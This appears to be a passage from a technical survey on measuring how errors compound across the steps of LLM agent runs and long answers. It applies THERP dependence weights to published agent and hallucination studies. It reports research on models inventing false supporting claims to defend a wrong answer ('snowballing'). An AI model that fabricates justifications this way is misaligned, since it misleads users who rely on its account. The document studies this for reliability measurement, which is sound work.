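Confidences calibrated one step at a time don't determine ρ, so they can't determine the chance of completing the whole procedure without error. For longer procedures, even the correlations between all pairs of steps are insufficient. That chance always equals the product of each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded, which is 1 minus the first-error hazard at that step. Lin and colleagues show that using each step's overall success rate instead gives an error no larger than the sum of the gaps between the two rates at every step after the first.

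In the 100-step example with high dependence, each step's success rate is 0.995 if all earlier steps succeeded and 0.99 overall. The gap of 0.005 at each of 99 steps gives a bound of 0.495, about twice the actual error of 0.24. The bound is less useful when coupling is stronger. Lin and colleagues find that in a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the correlation between each step's success and the success of all earlier steps reaches about 0.13.

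They also looked for this coupling in language models. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions, where the model's reasoning chains shared a context, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. The evidence was stronger in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. Both models tested there showed positive coupling, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying overall success rates underestimated the chance of a clean run. Positive dependence would produce this underestimate, so it can't alone explain multiplied confidences that are far too high. In that case, the analyst should check the confidences themselves.

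The multiplication rule assumes that no later step can repair a failure. Lin and colleagues note that an agent that retries a failed tool call breaks this assumption. They could instead label a step successful if the task can still be completed after it. These labels would combine correctly, but nobody can observe them directly while the agent is working.

### What success at different lengths can reveal

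Many evaluations record only whether an agent completed each task, and then plot the success rate against task length. In the chain with equal p, each extra step multiplies the chance of a clean run by 1 - h, where h is the first-error hazard. The curve therefore gives an estimate of h, but h = 0.005 could mean any of the following:

- independent errors with p = 0.005
- THERP's high dependence with p = 0.01
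- pure snowballing with p = 0.005 and any weight at all

The curves for independence and pure snowballing are identical. The high-dependence curve is about 0.995 times as high throughout, because its first step fails 1% of the time instead of 0.5%. Few evaluations could detect a difference this small, and a first step may be unusually hard for other reasons.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares how well several curve shapes fit 10,664 trajectories. A geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the success rate by the same factor, fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A constant hazard would produce this decline, but all three explanations above are equally consistent with it. In the other eight combinations, the success rate drops more sharply after a certain length, which no fixed p and a can reproduce.

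In the best-known analysis of this kind, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) uses data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Task length is the time a human needs. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, so its success rate has a half-life. If it completes one-day tasks half the time, it completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

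Ord also inferred from the fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The data don't establish the second inference, because an agent that slips in 2% of minutes and repairs half of its slips has the same curve as one that slips in 1% and repairs none.

The constant-hazard model also predicts that an agent will reach 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that across models the 80% length is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length. Ord later abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task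 Goes On*, concluding that the risk of failure falls as a task progresses.

The curve's falling hazard doesn't establish that the hazard falls within any task, or that success makes further success more likely. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's type of curve has an 80% length no more than a quarter of its 50% length, every task could have a constant hazard, with some tasks riskier than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao also shows that the same curve could come from tasks whose hazard rises as they go on. If the hazard did decline steadily within a task, THERP's chain alone couldn't explain it, because the chain would produce only a single drop, from p to (1 - a)p after the first step.

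Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, two attempts at a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a 60-minute task. If the hazard rises within tasks, the 60-minute attempt should succeed less often than the two 30-minute attempts both do. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and rejected the hypothesis that the average hazard stays constant or falls for five frontier models in one release of the task suite. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also requires that separate attempts are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which these data can't confirm.

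Even a perfect estimate of this hazard would describe only the risk of failure in a task that has not yet failed. It would not help estimate P(F|F), because a failed task counts as one failure however many of its later steps go wrong. Measuring P(F|F) requires letting the agent continue after an error and scoring each step that follows.

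## Estimating dependence from recorded runs

Although THERP's weights came from judgment, anyone with enough records can estimate them. Yang and Park did so for people operating a simulated nuclear plant. The formula they used also works for language models, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst scores the steps and which baseline the formula uses.

### Yang and Park's simulator study

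Suppose w participants fail an earlier action and m of them also fail a later one. The failure rate after a failure is then m/w. Yang and Park set this equal to a + (1 - a)k, where k is their symbol for the later action's basic error probability, and solve for the dependence weight:

a = (m/w - k) / (1 - k).

If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Yang and Park used data from an Idaho National Laboratory program that records errors on simplified simulators. Student operators followed a written procedure to raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Yang and Park chose students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. They give eight example pairs of actions, which the table identifies by step number.

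| Earlier and later action | Students who failed both | Failure rate on the earlier action | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 2 of 15 | 25% | 0.53 |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 1 of 12 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 1 of 16 | 6% | 1.00 |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 1 of 15 | 13% | 0.53 |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 2 of 15 | 13% | 1.00 |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 1 of 15 | 13% | 0.50 |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 1 of 15 | 33% | 0.20 |
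| 8.4 and 9.2 | 1 of 12 | 33% | 0.25 |

All eight weights are above THERP's moderate level of 1/7, but the counts are very small. The weight of 1.00 for steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 comes from one student, who failed both. Of the five students who failed step 8.4, one also failed step 8.7.1, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. Yang and Park conclude from the spread of the estimates that no single level can represent dependence between actions. They may be right, but a single weight of about 0.4 for every pair could also have produced these counts.

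Yang and Park then used regression to look for factors that predict the weight. Dependence was higher when two actions shared an area of the display, a type of task or a type of error. It was also higher when the actions involved different kinds of cognitive activity, perhaps because a diagnosis and the response to it are phases of one task. Sharing a procedure page or a type of component made no clear difference. Together, the six factors explained 37% of the variation. Three of the four significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence with six factors tested. They call the analysis preliminary.

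The regression equation gives a weight of 0.37 for two actions that differ on all six factors. Such unrelated actions are unlikely to be that dependent, so the weight may reflect something other than dependence.

The most likely explanation is the choice of k. Yang and Park set it to 0.001, SPAR-H's standard value for an action. With k this small, a is almost equal to m/w. If students failed an action a third of the time regardless of what came before, the formula would give it a weight of 0.33 even though the action was independent.

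The weight for steps 4.1 and 8.4 depends heavily on the choice of k. Students who failed step 4.1 failed step 8.4 53% of the time, so k = 0.001 gives a weight of 0.53. But students failed step 8.4 a third of the time overall, and setting k to that rate lowers the weight to (0.53 - 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.30.

Yang and Park imported k because they assumed that every action in the experiment already depended somewhat on earlier ones, so its observed failure rate couldn't be its basic error probability. The concern is fair, since snowballing does raise the pooled error rate above the basic one. But a standard value for plant operators is a poor estimate for students who failed some steps hundreds of times as often. The failure rate among students who had succeeded on the earlier action would be a better baseline, and records of language model runs usually contain plenty of such cases.

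### Defining and labeling the steps

An analyst who applies this method to a language model first has to decide what counts as a step and what counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues found that the definition of failure can largely determine the estimate. In their ALFWorld household tasks, a planning program calculated how far the agent was from its goal after every action. They then measured the correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps, comparing repeated attempts at the same game. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.04 if a step failed only when it took the agent further from the goal. It was 0.18 if success required an action the environment allowed, and 0.40 if success required progress toward the goal. They recommend reporting the results for every labeling rule.

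Some rules for labeling errors create dependence between the labels. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated actions as a category of error. This category is useful in a tool that warns agents about unproductive behavior. But whether an action is a repetition depends on the agent's earlier actions, so these labels would be correlated even if the agent chose its actions at random.

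Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found an extreme case. In their tasks, each tool transforms a number using a formula the model can't see, and the model must choose the next tool based on whether the result is odd or even. None of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the one correct sequence. After a wrong choice, the model had a different number and no way to work out the expected one.

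They then rescored the same recordings, counting a call as correct if it was right given the number the model actually held. They measure severity as 1 minus the ratio of the success rate after an error to the success rate before any error. In the pure snowballing model, these rates are (1 - a)(1 - p) and 1 - p, so severity equals a. With the new scoring, severity fell from 1 to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1 to 0.32 for ALLaM 2 7B. The original scoring had counted both fresh errors and inherited ones, which are wrong results from correctly processing a wrong earlier value.

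The records may also contain failures that are not model errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An analyst should label such failures separately.

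### Counting transitions and calculating the weight

Every pair of neighboring steps belongs in one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 200 trajectories of 50 steps each, which contain 9,800 such pairs:

| | Next step succeeds | Next step fails |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 9,610 | 92 |
| After a failure | 92 | 6 |

The failure rate is 6/98, or 6.1%, after a failure and 92/9,702, or 0.9%, after a success. In THERP's model, a is the difference between these rates, about 0.05 here. For the pure snowballing model, the analyst uses the failure rate after a success as k in Yang and Park's formula, which also gives about 0.05. The two estimates differ more when errors are common. For example, with failure rates of 60% after a failure and 30% after a success, the first method gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.43.

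Estimating dependence requires counts for all four combinations of success and failure in two successive model calls. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) sorts pairs of calls into these four groups but labels every case in which both calls fail a "propagation error". A model that failed each call independently 70% of the time would fail both in 49% of cases, so a high rate of joint failure isn't enough to show that the first error caused the second.

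Only 98 of the 9,800 pairs in the table begin with a failure, and only 6 of those also end with one. These counts are compatible with a true failure rate after an error of roughly 2% to 13%, so the weight could be anywhere from 0.01, which is almost no dependence, to 0.12, which is nearly THERP's moderate level. Estimating this rate to within two percentage points would take about 550 post-error steps, or some 55,000 steps in all. For a model that fails one step in 1,000, it would take nearly half a million steps.

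An error on the last step of a run contributes nothing to the estimate of dependence because no step follows it. In the four-step tasks that Noorain and colleagues gave to Llama 3.3 70B, six of the model's seven errors came on the last step.

Even these margins are too narrow if errors come in long runs. An agent that gets stuck and fails 30 times in a row produces 29 pairs of consecutive failures, but those pairs are closer to one piece of evidence than to 29. The analyst should therefore resample whole trajectories: draw 200 trajectories at random from the 200 recorded, allowing repeats, and recalculate a. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for a. If the records include several attempts at each task, the analyst should draw whole tasks instead, as Lin and colleagues did with their games.

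### When differences in difficulty look like dependence

A positive weight doesn't prove that one error makes another more likely. Suppose a model fails 2% of steps on half of its tasks and 18% on the other half, with all steps independent. The pooled error rate is 10%. But nine failures in ten come from the hard tasks, so the step after a failure fails with probability 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.164. Using the pooled rate as the baseline gives

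a = (0.164 - 0.10) / (1 - 0.10) = 0.07.

Comparing the failure rate after a failure with the failure rate after a success gives the same result. An analyst would report slightly more than low dependence, although no error affected the next step. In general, the false weight equals the variance of the error rates across tasks divided by r(1 - r), where r is the pooled error rate.

Differences in difficulty can be very large. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model made errors together when judging a teammate in the card game Hanabi. A statistical model based only on the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected under independence.

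Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured errors in tasks where a model must keep track of a changing state, such as the order of items in a list. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. They interpret this nearly threefold increase as evidence that errors propagate. In THERP's terms the weight is 0.058, close to low dependence. But errors that were independent within each trace would produce almost the same rates, 3.1% and 8.7%, if one trace in ten had an error rate of 16% and the rest had 1.9%.

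Comparing steps that are further apart can help distinguish the two explanations. In THERP's chain, a correlation of 0.07 between neighboring steps falls to 0.005 between steps two apart, whereas in the example with easy and hard tasks it stays at 0.07 at any distance. A correlation that barely declines with distance therefore suggests differences between tasks, although an error that permanently changed the model's behavior could produce a similar pattern.

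A stronger remedy is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. The analyst compares how often step 7 failed in runs where step 6 failed and in runs where step 6 succeeded. Yang and Park's design makes the same comparison, but their students presumably differed in ability, and a weak student is more likely to fail both actions. Repeated runs of one model don't have this problem. When Lin and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at the same household game, the correlation under their most lenient label fell from 0.08 to 0.04, so about half of the apparent dependence had come from differences between games.

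*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared steps within the same trajectory. In the data, 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times, and Lee kept the cases in which a model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. A call counted as off the usual path if it used a tool that most successful runs did not use. After allowing each trajectory its own baseline rate, one such call raised the chance that the next would also be off the path by 22.7 percentage points, with an interval of 20.2 to 25.2.

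If every off-path call were an error, this would be a weight of 0.23, between moderate and high dependence. But some of these calls may be useful, and an agent that opens an unusual tool will often need it several times in a row. Agents also retried the same failed tool in about 47% of error events. And the baseline for each trajectory can't correct for a difficult stretch within it.

Comparing steps within a trajectory also lowers the estimate. Suppose a 10-step run contains two errors at random positions. After an error, only one of the other nine steps is wrong, so the next step fails 11% of the time. After a success, two of the other nine are wrong, so the next step fails 22% of the time. An error therefore appears to make the next one less likely, even though the positions are random. This bias, which economists call Nickell bias, is -1/(n - 1) in a run of n steps. The tasks in Lee's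 data take about 20 turns on average, so the bias is roughly -0.05 and the true persistence is probably somewhat higher than 0.23.

Another approach is a regression with random intercepts, which gives each task its own error rate but assumes that these rates follow a common distribution. Such models normally also assume that a task's error rate is unrelated to the other predictors. That assumption fails here because one predictor is the previous outcome, and failures are more likely on hard tasks. The problem usually arises at the first step. That step has no predecessor, so many analysts don't model it and use its outcome only to predict the second. The regression then attributes some of the effect of task difficulty to dependence, and the estimate of a is too high. Modeling the first step as well, with the same task-specific error rate, removes this bias if the rest of the model is correct.

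### Separating dependence from position

If errors become more common later in a trajectory, late failures will tend to occur next to other failures even when the steps are independent. A steeper rise in the error rate makes this effect larger. Guo and colleagues fitted their results with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. Over 60 steps, independent errors at those rates would produce a false dependence weight of about 0.006, a tenth of the weight they measured. If the rate instead jumped from 1% to 20% halfway through, the false weight would be about 0.10.

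The simplest correction is to compare steps that follow an error with steps that follow a success at the same position in the same task. This matters for Noorain and colleagues' weights of 0.15 and 0.32 because steps after an error are more likely than other steps to come late in a long chain. Llama 3.1 8B made more mistakes on longer chains even when its history contained no errors, so part of the weight reported for it may be an effect of position.

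An apparent effect of step position can come from another variable that changes with position. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave models a 400-step record-keeping task in which they had to recognize records they had already seen. Qwen3-8B's error rate in recognizing records rose about sixfold after step 200. But only the later steps could include repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier. For repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model's miss rate was no higher after step 200 than before it.

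Dividing the data by position also leaves fewer observations in each group. The first-error hazard late in a trajectory is estimated only from runs that have had no errors so far, and these become scarce. For a smaller Qwen3 model, Serval had only 56 steps from such runs after step 200, too few to tell whether the hazard had changed.

### Replacing an error in the history

An experiment can remove most of these problems. Suppose a model makes an error at step 12. The analyst makes two copies of the context at that point, one with the error and one with a correct step in its place. The model then attempts step 13 many times from each copy. The task, the position and the earlier history are identical, so a difference in the failure rate must come from the replaced step.

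The weight follows from Yang and Park's formula, with the failure rate after the error replacing m/w and the failure rate after the correction as k. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the model would fail 18% of the time from either copy of a hard task and 2% of the time from either copy of an easy one, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

Replacement also makes better use of rare errors. Fifty attempts from each of the 98 errors in the earlier table would give 4,900 post-error steps instead of 98. The interval must still come from resampling the original trajectories, because 50 attempts from one error provide no information about other errors.

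The correct step should resemble the model's own writing, or the analyst may measure the model's reaction to an unfamiliar style. If the agent uses outside tools, their state also has to match the corrected step, because changing the text of a command that deleted the wrong file doesn't restore the file.

It is often easier to do the reverse and plant an error in a correct history, since correct steps are plentiful. Serval, for example, changed only one count in the model's earlier output. But planted errors may not have the same effect as natural ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models carried forward errors planted in their written reasoning in 4% of cases on the easiest of three datasets, 22% on the next and 41% on the hardest. The types of planted error also differed between datasets, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Still, natural errors are concentrated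 on difficult steps, so an analyst who plants errors at random could underestimate the effect of natural ones.

A replacement experiment measures only the effect of having the error in the context. A common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, is present in both copies, so its effect cancels out. This narrower estimate is the one needed for deciding whether to remove errors from a model's context. Predicting how often two steps will both fail requires including common causes, as Swain and Guttmann intended, and the estimate from unaltered runs of the task does include them.

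### When the judge's mistakes are correlated

Many steps have no answer that a program can check, so analysts often use another language model as a judge to label them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that even the strongest judge in its tests labeled only 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 65.8% of trajectories.

If the judge's mistakes are independent, they make dependence look weaker than it is. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the true weight is 0.5, while the judge gives the wrong label to 5% of steps at random. It then marks 5.9% of steps as failures, but more than four-fifths of those steps are correct. The weight calculated from its labels is only 0.07, which is close to THERP's low dependence level even though the true level is high.

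Correlated mistakes by the judge can make the model's errors look more dependent than they are. After flagging one step, a judge may apply a stricter standard to the next, or may reject it because it builds on something the judge wrongly marked as false. If the judge flags 30% of the steps that follow a flagged step, regardless of their quality, the measured P(F|F) will be 30% even when the model's errors are independent.

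When judges misplace an error, they also tend to miss by only a small distance. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that when judges misplaced the first error in short solutions, 45% to 60% of their guesses were within one step of it. If a judge flags both the real error and a correct step beside it, one isolated error is recorded as two consecutive failures.

Scoring each step in a separate request, without showing the judge its earlier verdicts, should reduce this problem. The analyst can also test for it by giving the judge trajectories in which every step is known to be correct. Any failures the judge reports are then false alarms, and if they cluster, the judge is adding dependence.

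## False claims that follow false claims in written answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of snowballing, in which a model that has already given a wrong answer makes further false claims to justify it, including claims it would reject if asked about them separately. The paper proposed that some hallucinations arise this way rather than from ignorance.

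They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The correct answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can a traveler get from one city to another? The correct answer was always no.

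These problems take several steps of reasoning, but both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and gave an explanation afterward. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether 13 is a factor of 9,677 in a new session that didn't include the original answer, and it answered no.

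| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

The 69% may be an error, since the counts given with it, 98 out of 153, equal 64%. The averages also combine tasks with very different results. ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors even in a new session, so many of its errors about primes may simply reflect weak arithmetic.

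### Complete dependence or a forced consequence

Suppose the yes/no answer is one step and the supporting claim is the next. The models justified every wrong answer, and each of those justifications had to contain something false. The probability of failing the second step after failing the first, P(F|F), is therefore 1, which THERP calls complete dependence.

But the design of the questions guarantees this result. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a model that says it isn't prime and then gives a factorization must say something false. Yang and Park's formula gives a weight of 1 here whatever baseline the analyst chooses. A correct answer also has no comparable next step, because a model that calls the number prime has no factorization to get wrong. This resembles the case of Swain and Guttmann's technician, whose faulty test setup made the first setpoint appear to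 need adjusting every time.

The model could avoid another false claim only by withdrawing its answer, which Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a few cases. The probability that a model sticks to a wrong answer would be a more informative measure of dependence than the probability that its defense of that answer is false.

The new-session test is better evidence because it removes the wrong answer from the context. GPT-4 had asserted all of these false claims, yet it accepted only about 13% of them when asked about each one in a new session. That 13% isn't a basic error probability, because Zhang and colleagues selected only false claims that the model had already made, and the model had to judge a claim instead of producing one. A model inclined to answer "no" to questions about divisibility would also do well on this test. Including true claims would show how much of the rejection rate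 came from this tendency.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced the average share of wrong answers from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained false claims that it could recognize as false when it considered them separately. The prompt therefore made a first error much rarer, but there is little sign that it helped GPT-4 recover from one.

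### Recovery in reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and often question what they have written. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models by cutting off each model's own chain at a chosen point, adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and letting the model continue from there eight times.

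Most of the models nearly always reached the right answer in a majority of the eight continuations. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were planted one after another, with some reasoning in between. The models often wrote "Wait" and checked the planted text, which lengthened their reasoning. A false fact made the reasoning 11% to 21% longer in seven of the nine models and much longer in the other two.

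In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols, to which a reasoning model repeatedly gave hallucinated answers. When the question was sound, the model later adopted 46% of the false claims it had introduced and corrected or rejected the rest. When the question contained planted errors, it adopted 56%. The researchers also edited the reasoning to correct it, but only 22.5% of these edits reversed the hallucinated outcome.

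Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had already solved, whereas Lu and colleagues studied questions that their model consistently got wrong. A model can detect a false step in algebra by redoing the algebra, but it has no similar way to check a protocol detail it never learned. Recovery on ordinary tasks probably falls between these results and depends on whether the model has learned enough to detect the error.

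Neither experiment gives a dependence weight, because a correct final answer doesn't show how many earlier steps went wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by labeling more than 200,000 reasoning steps from three models. In the one model trained specifically for reasoning, 14% of steps introduced something false or unsupported, while the reasoning as a whole was off track at 28% of steps. At least half of the off-track steps therefore contained no new error. Counting every off-track step as a failure would indicate much more dependence than counting only new errors.

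The labeling rules also favored persistence. The labels partly depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers removed trajectories that broke their rules for moving between states, including cases of "severe logical epiphany", presumably sudden, unexplained recoveries. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of such work, notes that longer reasoning creates more opportunities for both correction and error, so a fair test has to count both.

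### Consecutive claims in Qwen3's answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the counts needed to estimate dependence. Four models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion (B) parameters, wrote long factual answers to open-ended prompts with their reasoning mode switched off. Anthropic's model Claude then split each answer into individual factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, and labeled it supported (S) or unsupported (U).

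Each pair of neighboring claims gives one observation. Some topics are much better known than others, so Chakrabarti also reported results for mixed answers only, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. In these answers, the relative risk, P(U|U) divided by P(U|S), rises steadily with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71.

The last two columns below convert these rates to dependence weights, using the two methods from the previous section.

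| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Weight in THERP's model | Weight in the snowballing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In the first of these conversions, the smallest model is close to THERP's low level. The other three are between moderate and high, nearer to moderate. The THERP weights for these three have a sampling error of about 0.04 in either direction. For the 0.6B model, the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.11.

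### Whether larger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models snowball faster holds for the relative risk, but from 1.7B parameters upward the THERP weight hardly changes and the snowballing weight falls.

The disagreement comes from the arithmetic. Like the ratio of P(F|F) to p, the relative risk grows as errors become rarer, even if a stays the same. In THERP's model, it equals

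1 + a / P(U|S).

With the weight *a* fixed at 0.20, the formula predicts relative risks of 1.42, 1.51 and 1.69 for the three larger models, close to the measured values of 1.40, 1.54 and 1.71. A constant weight therefore accounts for almost all of the increase in relative risk above 1.7B.

Easterling's alternative to the THERP formulas, which multiplies the odds of failure, leads to a similar conclusion. For the 0.6B model, the odds of an unsupported claim are about 1.4 times as high after another unsupported claim. For the three larger models, they are 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 times as high. The smallest model looks different on most of these measures, but the larger ones have about the same dependence as each other.

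Readers of the answers may care most about P(U|U) itself, the probability that the claim after an unsupported one is also unsupported. It falls from 0.80 for the 0.6B model to 0.50 for the 8B model.

The same problem affects Chakrabarti's measure of how accuracy declines over an answer. On the same benchmark, the unsupported share rises by 49% from start to end for the 1.7B model and by 153% for a 32B model. But in percentage points, the increases are about 19 (from 38% to 57%) and 17 (from 11% to 28%).

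*PHRBench* (2026) has a similar pattern. It compares models' accuracy when the prompt includes a false premise with their accuracy when the added information is true. Qwen2.5 models lost similar shares of their correct answers to the false premise, 16% at 1.5B and 15% at 72B, although the drop in percentage points was twice as large for the 72B model (8 against 4). The larger model also explicitly corrected the premise more often, in 26% of responses against 8%. Some differences between models remain on a relative scale, since GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its correct answers. These premises came from the prompt, though, and a model may treat its own earlier claims differently.

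### Topic differences and the automated verifier

The THERP weights in the full sample are 0.21, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.42. Restricting the sample to mixed answers halves the weight for the three larger models, so differences between topics evidently account for much of the raw dependence. They could also account for the rest. If the 8B model's claims were all independent, but 15% were unsupported in half of its mixed answers and 59% in the other half, the unsupported rate would be 0.29 after a supported claim and 0.50 after an unsupported one, as in the table.

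Such differences are realistic. Chakrabarti's analysis of how errors change with position estimates how much the 8B model's answers differ from one another. It implies that roughly 12% of claims are unsupported in an answer one standard deviation better than the typical one, and roughly 60% in an answer one standard deviation worse. That estimate covers all answers, including those that aren't mixed, and it would include any real snowballing as a difference between answers. Still, the pair counts alone can't rule out that topic explains the whole weight.

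The rising error rate within an answer is a smaller problem. For the 8B model, the share of unsupported claims rises from about 21% at the start to 42% at the end, which would create a false weight of only about 0.02.

The restriction also introduces a bias in the other direction, because it discards answers made up entirely of unsupported claims, which contain many U-U pairs. If a model wrote eight independent claims per answer, each with a 79% chance of being unsupported, the mixed answers alone would give a weight of -0.05. At a 35% chance, the bias would be -0.02. The restriction keeps 30% of the 0.6B model's pairs, compared with 75% of the 8B model's, so the 0.6B model's low weight may be partly a product of the method.

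Comparing several answers to the same prompt would deal with much of this, but less neatly than in a set procedure, because in free writing, claims in the same position in different answers may be about different subjects. Chakrabarti generated 25 answers per prompt for another test, so the answers needed for this comparison probably exist.

Predicting whether an answer will be free of unsupported claims requires the full sample, because the mixed sample excludes all such answers by definition.

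All the labels come from one automated verifier, and Chakrabarti lists a human spot check and a second judge as work still to do. If the verifier mislabeled 10% of claims at random, the 8B model's measured weight of 0.21 would correspond to a true weight of about 0.34. Mistakes that cluster would instead raise the measured weight above the true one. There is reason to expect some clustering, because "unsupported" includes claims for which the search found no evidence, and on an obscure subject that may apply to several true claims in a row.

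Chakrabarti's main safeguard is a signal computed from the models' token probabilities without using the labels. It ranks a random unsupported token as riskier than a random supported one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives some reassurance about individual labels, but it doesn't test whether the verifier's mistakes cluster.

Splitting text into small claims can also reintroduce forced consequences like those in the prime-number questions. Suppose an answer invents a literary prize, then names the year it was awarded and the winning book. The verifier would probably mark all three claims as unsupported, though the model has arguably made one error and filled in its details. A run of such claims raises P(U|U) just as a run of unrelated mistakes would, even though the two differ greatly in practical importance.

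### Changing the text between two claims

Chakrabarti also ran an experiment on the words that connect one claim to the next. It compares a model's probability for each possible next token with the probability from a larger model of the same family. For each token, the disagreement is

δ = log(smaller model's probability) - log(larger model's probability).

The average of δ measures the overall gap between the two models, and the variance of δ measures how much that gap differs from token to token. The intervention adjusts the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance to a half or three-quarters of its original value without changing the average. This makes the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the two models disagree by an unusual amount.

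Chakrabarti selected answers with two unsupported claims in a row and applied the intervention only to the text between them. The smaller model then wrote a new second claim, and the verifier checked it. Across seven models from three families, the intervention prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims.

These percentages need a different baseline because Chakrabarti chose only answers whose original second claim was unsupported. Any change that led the model to write a different claim would have replaced some unsupported claims with supported ones. The experiment had no condition in which the model simply tried again, but the rates from mixed answers roughly indicate what would have happened.

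| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after the stronger intervention | Unsupported after the weaker intervention | Expected from an ordinary new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| 4B | 50% | 48% | 60% |
| 8B | 67% | 61% | 50% |

Only the 4B model did better than expected, and each result rests on 18 to 29 claims. The comparison is inexact because the experiment used prompts on which every model in the family had produced suitable runs of unsupported claims. These prompts may be harder than average, in which case an ordinary new attempt would also fail more often. Even so, this part of the experiment provides little evidence that the intervention works better than an ordinary new attempt.

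A broader version of the intervention is more convincing. It acted throughout the rest of the answer, wherever the larger model strongly preferred a token that the smaller one underrated. For the 8B model, the unsupported share of the remaining claims fell from 35% to 13%. Across six models, that share fell by between 35% and 74%. The original claims weren't all unsupported in this version, so a second try alone would not be expected to help. When Chakrabarti set the intervention to increase the variance instead, the Qwen3 models improved little or got worse, although the software limited the size of the increase. The reported reductions are probably too high, because they come from the best of several settings for each model, with only about 20 answers for each Qwen3 model.

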